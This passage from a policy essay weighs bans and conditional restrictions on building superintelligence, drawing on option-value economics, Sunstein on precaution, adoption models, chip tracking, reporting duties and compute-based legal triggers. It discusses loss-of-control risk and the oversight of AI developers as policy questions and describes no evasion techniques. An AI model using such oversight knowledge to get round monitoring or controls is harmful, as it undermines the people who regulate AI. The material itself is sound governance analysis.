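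### Keeping the option open

Economists have studied a similar choice about whether to develop wild land whose future value is unknown. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) argued that the usual calculation undervalued leaving the land alone. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the argument with two periods. The owner can develop the land in either period but can never undo the development, and by the second period will know what the land is worth both developed and undeveloped.

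Suppose that in the second period development will prove either 100 better than preservation or 100 worse, with equal odds. The average difference is zero, but an owner who waits can choose to develop only if it proves better, which is worth 50 on average. That 50 is the option value of waiting, and developing at once makes sense only if the first period's profit exceeds it. This holds even for an owner who is not averse to risk. Fisher remarks that generations of cost-benefit analysts, himself included, had instead replaced the uncertain benefits with their average.

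Building superintelligence, like developing the land, might be impossible to undo, so a ban has an option value on top of the harm it is expected to prevent. But the costs of a policy can be irreversible too, as the OECD points out, for instance when a company has bought equipment that has only one use. Repealing a ban will not bring back the research teams that broke up or the patients who died while it was in force. The option is also worth something only if people learn while they wait. A ban that stops the research needed to judge whether AI is safe might last for decades and leave people no better informed.

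A single government that refuses to build superintelligence keeps the option open only if its rivals refuse too, whereas Arrow and Fisher's landowner controls the land and can keep the option open alone.

### What precaution requires

People who want to restrict an unproven danger often appeal to the precautionary principle. A strong version, the Wingspread Declaration of 1998, says that whoever proposes a risky activity should bear the burden of proof. The Statement on Superintelligence places the burden similarly, because development would stay illegal until scientists agreed it was safe.

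The best-known critic of the precautionary principle is the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who objects in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) that it "leads in no direction at all", because both regulation and inaction create risks. If a ban on AI would delay a vaccine, a government that must avoid every risk can neither impose the ban nor decline to impose it. He thinks the principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some risks and overlook others. For example, they feel a loss more keenly than a missed gain, and they tend to think of nature as benign. This is a good objection to the principle as a slogan, but it is weaker against the test above, which takes the downsides of a ban into account.

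Sunstein still supported precaution in some cases, and *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) proposes two narrower principles. The first is that when harm would be irreversible and regulators know little about its size or likelihood, they should accept some burden now to keep the option of preventing it later. The second is that they should take special care to guard against the worst case when the outcome could be catastrophic.

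Sunstein's later article *'We simply do not know'* considers what regulators should do when nobody can put a probability on the danger, and gives AI as an example. One answer is maximin, which means choosing the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. It would be foolish to apply this rule to everything. For example, maximin would ban a new technology that could bring annual net benefits of $2 billion or a net loss of $10 million, even though society could easily bear that loss. Sunstein thinks maximin makes most sense when one policy's worst case is far worse than the other's and avoiding it sacrifices little.

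AI meets the first condition better than the second. An article in Lawfare calls AI a prime example of a technology that justifies a maximin approach, since waiting to quantify the costs and benefits leaves people exposed to catastrophe. But Sunstein warns that eliminating AI's worst cases would also mean losing extraordinary gains in health, safety and wealth. He still accepts strong protective measures against a genuine catastrophe of unknown probability when it would be imprudent to "wait and learn", so the argument again depends on q.

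### Learning by waiting and learning by use

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) asks how quickly society should adopt a technology that might turn out to be disastrous. In the paper's main example, the chance of disaster is 20 per cent. If there is a disaster, it takes 20 years to arrive on average, and half of the industries using the technology then cannot switch back. Each year without a disaster is mild evidence that there will never be one. On these assumptions, the chance falls to about 8 per cent after 20 years without a disaster.

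The best policy in the model is to adopt the technology first in the industries where a disaster would do least damage, then in others as confidence grows. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the technology raises annual economic growth from 2 to 2.6 per cent, and almost 60 years if it raises growth to 3.8 per cent.

People should adopt a more powerful technology more slowly, odd as that seems, because it also does more damage when it goes wrong. When output is growing quickly, most of the benefit also lies far in the future, so a short delay loses little of it. In industries where the damage would be smaller than what the technology produces, people should instead adopt a more powerful technology faster. Private companies that bear only part of the damage adopt too early in both cases, so temporarily barring the technology from the most dangerous industries can work better than leaving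 the decision to them.

Acemoglu and Lensman urge caution about their conclusions, which depend on simplifying assumptions. They study the spread of a technology that already works, so their model has no equivalent of p. They also assume that society learns about the danger at the same rate regardless of how many people use the technology.

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) shows how much depends on that last assumption. Suppose that using AI brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, but that harmful AI also does damage of 3 per period. If people cannot learn whether the AI is harmful, they should use it only when the chance of harm is below a third. If one period of full use reveals whether it is harmful and people can then stop, they should use it as long as the chance is below a half, because trying it out produces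 information that waiting would not. If they cannot stop, there is again a case for caution, although starting on a small scale may still be worthwhile.

The model that fits best depends on the harm. Gans focuses mainly on disinformation, lost jobs and cyberattacks, which people can observe and sometimes reverse, and he notes that fears of catastrophe mostly concern more general AI. Since nobody would want to learn about a loss of control by experiencing one, a government could restrict the training of much stronger AI models while allowing wide use of existing ones in order to learn from that use. The draft treaty to prevent superintelligence takes roughly this approach.

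### Unknown numbers, vast harms and the cost of delay

The most obvious objection to the test is that nobody knows the inputs, so anyone who quotes a single result from the formula is claiming to know far more than they do. Errors in the inputs also multiply. If q, r and H are each 30 per cent too high in the first example, correcting them lowers qrH from 150 to about 68, and the ban is worthwhile only when p exceeds 27 per cent instead of 5. If each is double its true value, the ban is never worthwhile.

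The test can still help when people give only a range for p. Sunstein describes breakeven analysis, in which regulators ask how large a benefit would have to be to justify the cost. If a rule costs $100 million and its benefits are between $150 million and $5 billion, they should adopt it even without a more exact estimate. Similarly, if experts' estimates of p run from 10 to 90 per cent, the narrow ban with little warning passes at every estimate, so legislators don't need to settle the feasibility dispute before deciding on it. The broad ban passes at some estimates and fails at others, so that decision depends on who is right about feasibility.

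Tiny probabilities of vast harm cause a different problem. If H is 100 million instead of 1,000, the narrow ban is worthwhile when p exceeds about one in three million. Almost any frightening story could then justify a ban, including the Soviet ambassador's story about fields of sound that drive sailors mad. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, whose version of the precautionary principle Sunstein discusses, would consider only credible threats, though someone still has to judge which threats are credible. Budgets are also limited. Sunstein imagines a society that spends so much on preventing each of hundreds of possible catastrophes that it has nothing left for dangers that are nearly certain.

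The benefit B could also be enormous, since superintelligence might cure most diseases. If B exceeded qrH, no value of p would justify a ban. Someone who enters the most frightening harm but only a modest benefit has largely decided the answer beforehand.

This objection applies better to artificial hurricanes than to AI, because many AI researchers do not regard the danger from AI as remote. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* cites a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, in which 38 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. These are opinions rather than measurements, but a probability that high would matter even if H were not astronomical.

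Delay can also do harm that is easy to miss in the formula. B grows with every year of a ban, so it should be larger for a thirty-year ban than for a three-year one. The share of harm averted, r, may even be negative if careful companies obey the ban while careless ones carry on, or if chips accumulate during a pause and allow a sudden leap when it ends. No value of p could then justify the ban, however large the harm.

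### Cheaper ways to gain time

Governments can do little about p, which depends on how the world works, but they can reduce q. Barnett's August 2026 paper sets out measures meant to do this at relatively small cost. The measures are meant to let governments halt AI development later if they come to think they must, not to halt it now.

Reporting duties make it less likely that a company will build a dangerous model before officials hear of it. At a minimum, Barnett wants companies to report safety incidents, their stocks of chips and their models' capabilities, and wants protection for employees who report wrongdoing. Governments could go further with outside audits, interviews with staff, or inspectors based permanently at companies, as at American nuclear power stations. Barnett also wants the United States and China to exchange information about their data centres and unreleased models,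 which would give each some warning of what the other was doing.

Evaluations are supposed to show when to act, but Barnett concedes that benchmarks often miss important abilities and that a score is hard to convert into a level of risk. Frequent testing might therefore reduce q by less than its supporters hope.

To enforce a later ban, governments would have to know where the chips were. Barnett suggests that new AI chips should work only if they can securely confirm their location. He would also limit direct sales to small buyers and encourage them to rent computing power from large data centres instead. That would keep the chips in fewer places, but it would also make small companies and universities more dependent on a few large firms, and that drawback may not be small. Barnett also wants governments to fund research into chip-monitoring methods that could withstand attacks by other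 states.

A warning is of little use to a government that has no power to act on it. Legislators could authorise an agency in advance to stop a training run for a limited time, and require the agency to seek their approval for anything longer. Britain had no such power in place for cloning, but managed by passing an emergency law. The US Congress never agreed on a cloning ban, so it has more reason to settle the details before an emergency.

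Barnett sorts the ways of losing control by how easily governments could recover. They could reverse a refusal to accept inspections. It would be hard to round up chips once they had spread widely, and almost impossible to undo the creation of a dangerous model or the discovery of a better algorithm. This is a sensible guide to what to do first, but none of his measures stops algorithms from improving, so they gain only limited time. Restrictions on research might stop that improvement, but they would be much more burdensome.

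Barnett also argues that governments should act early because nobody can see the points of no return in advance. By itself, that reasoning could justify banning anything, however early. It is convincing for chip tracking and reporting because a government would lose little by introducing them too soon.

### Rules that wait for a sign

*Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) recommends that governments normally regulate new technologies in steps, revising the rules as they learn, and plan separately for extreme risks. Conditional rules are one way to do this. Few people have tried them on a capability that did not yet exist, but Britain's limit on embryo research comes close.

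In 1984 a committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended that scientists not keep human embryos in the laboratory for more than 14 days. The primitive streak, a line of cells that marks where the body will form, appears at about that time. After this an embryo can rarely, if ever, split into twins. Parliament adopted the limit in 1990. The law forbids keeping an embryo after the streak has appeared, and treats the streak as having appeared by the end of the fourteenth day. Laboratories can therefore apply the limit by counting days, without scientists having to agree about what they see under a microscope.

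This was formally a fixed limit, but it worked like a conditional rule because it restricted almost nothing until scientists could grow embryos for that long. In 2016, teams in Cambridge and New York kept embryos alive for 12 or 13 days, then ended the experiments because of the limit. In the test's terms, C was close to zero for 26 years and began to rise just as the capability arrived. Counting days also has a weakness, because scientists can now make structures resembling early embryos from stem cells, and the law does not clearly cover them.

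For AI, the closest equivalent to counting days is counting the operations used in training. Under the European Union's AI Act, a company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold of 10^25 operations or learning that it will cross it. The Commission can also decide itself to designate a model as posing systemic risk, for instance after a warning from a panel of independent scientists. Designation does not halt a company's work, but the Commission can order the company to restrict or withdraw a model.

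American states rely more on the companies to set their own limits. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The largest developers must publish how they decide whether a model could cause a catastrophe and what they will do if it could. They have 15 days to report a serious safety incident, while New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, allows 72 hours. California's law sets no level of capability at which development must stop, but the state can fine a company up to $1 million for breaking its own published plan. A threshold that a company sets for itself can therefore have some legal force, though the fine is trivial for a company that spends billions on computing.

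Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated progress shows how a company can write a trigger that responds to forecasts. When Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it had met this threshold, it relied on its forecasts and overall pace rather than observations of current models. The announcement came in an amended S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the American public.

A trigger based only on observation may come too late when progress is accelerating, so including expectations should reduce q. But only the company knows what it expects, whereas outsiders can check an observation, at least in principle. The company can honestly change its forecast from one month to the next, and a less scrupulous one could delay the trigger by claiming to be pessimistic about its own research.

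### Who decides that the sign has appeared?

The company usually knows first, but it also has the most to lose from a halt. Anthropic set its own threshold and judged when it had met it. METR later found that Anthropic's August report had understated how much AI was speeding up the company's research, but the public learned this only in November. METR could examine the evidence because Anthropic gave it access, and Anthropic decided what readers would see.

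Regulators have less to gain from a favourable answer but usually know less than the company. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, analyse a version of this problem in which developers and regulators hold different beliefs about the risk and the regulator cannot observe what a developer expects. A tax on the harm does not produce the best result in these conditions. Their solution is for the regulator to first decide whether to allow immediate release or require limited testing, then use the test results to approve or withdraw the system. For the most dangerous systems, the testing would have to start before the company used them internally.

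The regulator also needs a standard of proof. Criminal courts ask for near certainty and civil courts for better than even odds, but the standard here should probably be lower, because wrongly allowing the work could do much more harm than wrongly stopping it. Under the figures for the narrow ban, stopping the work means a loss of at most 55, and it averts harm of 500 if the alarm is right and this is the last chance to act. The regulator should then stop the work if the chance that both conditions hold exceeds 11 per cent. At such a low standard, most alarms could be false, and companies and voters would soon lose patience if each one led to a ban. A short halt is easier to defend, as long as the agency has to complete its tests by a fixed date.

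A legislature could also let more than one party report signs that a disputed capability is emerging. The company would have to report any it saw, and an outside evaluator with a legal right to the evidence could report them independently. The regulator would rule on reports from both. The main trigger for restrictions would be something all three could measure, such as training compute or performance on an agreed set of research tasks. The company's own forecast could bring the restrictions forward but never delay them.
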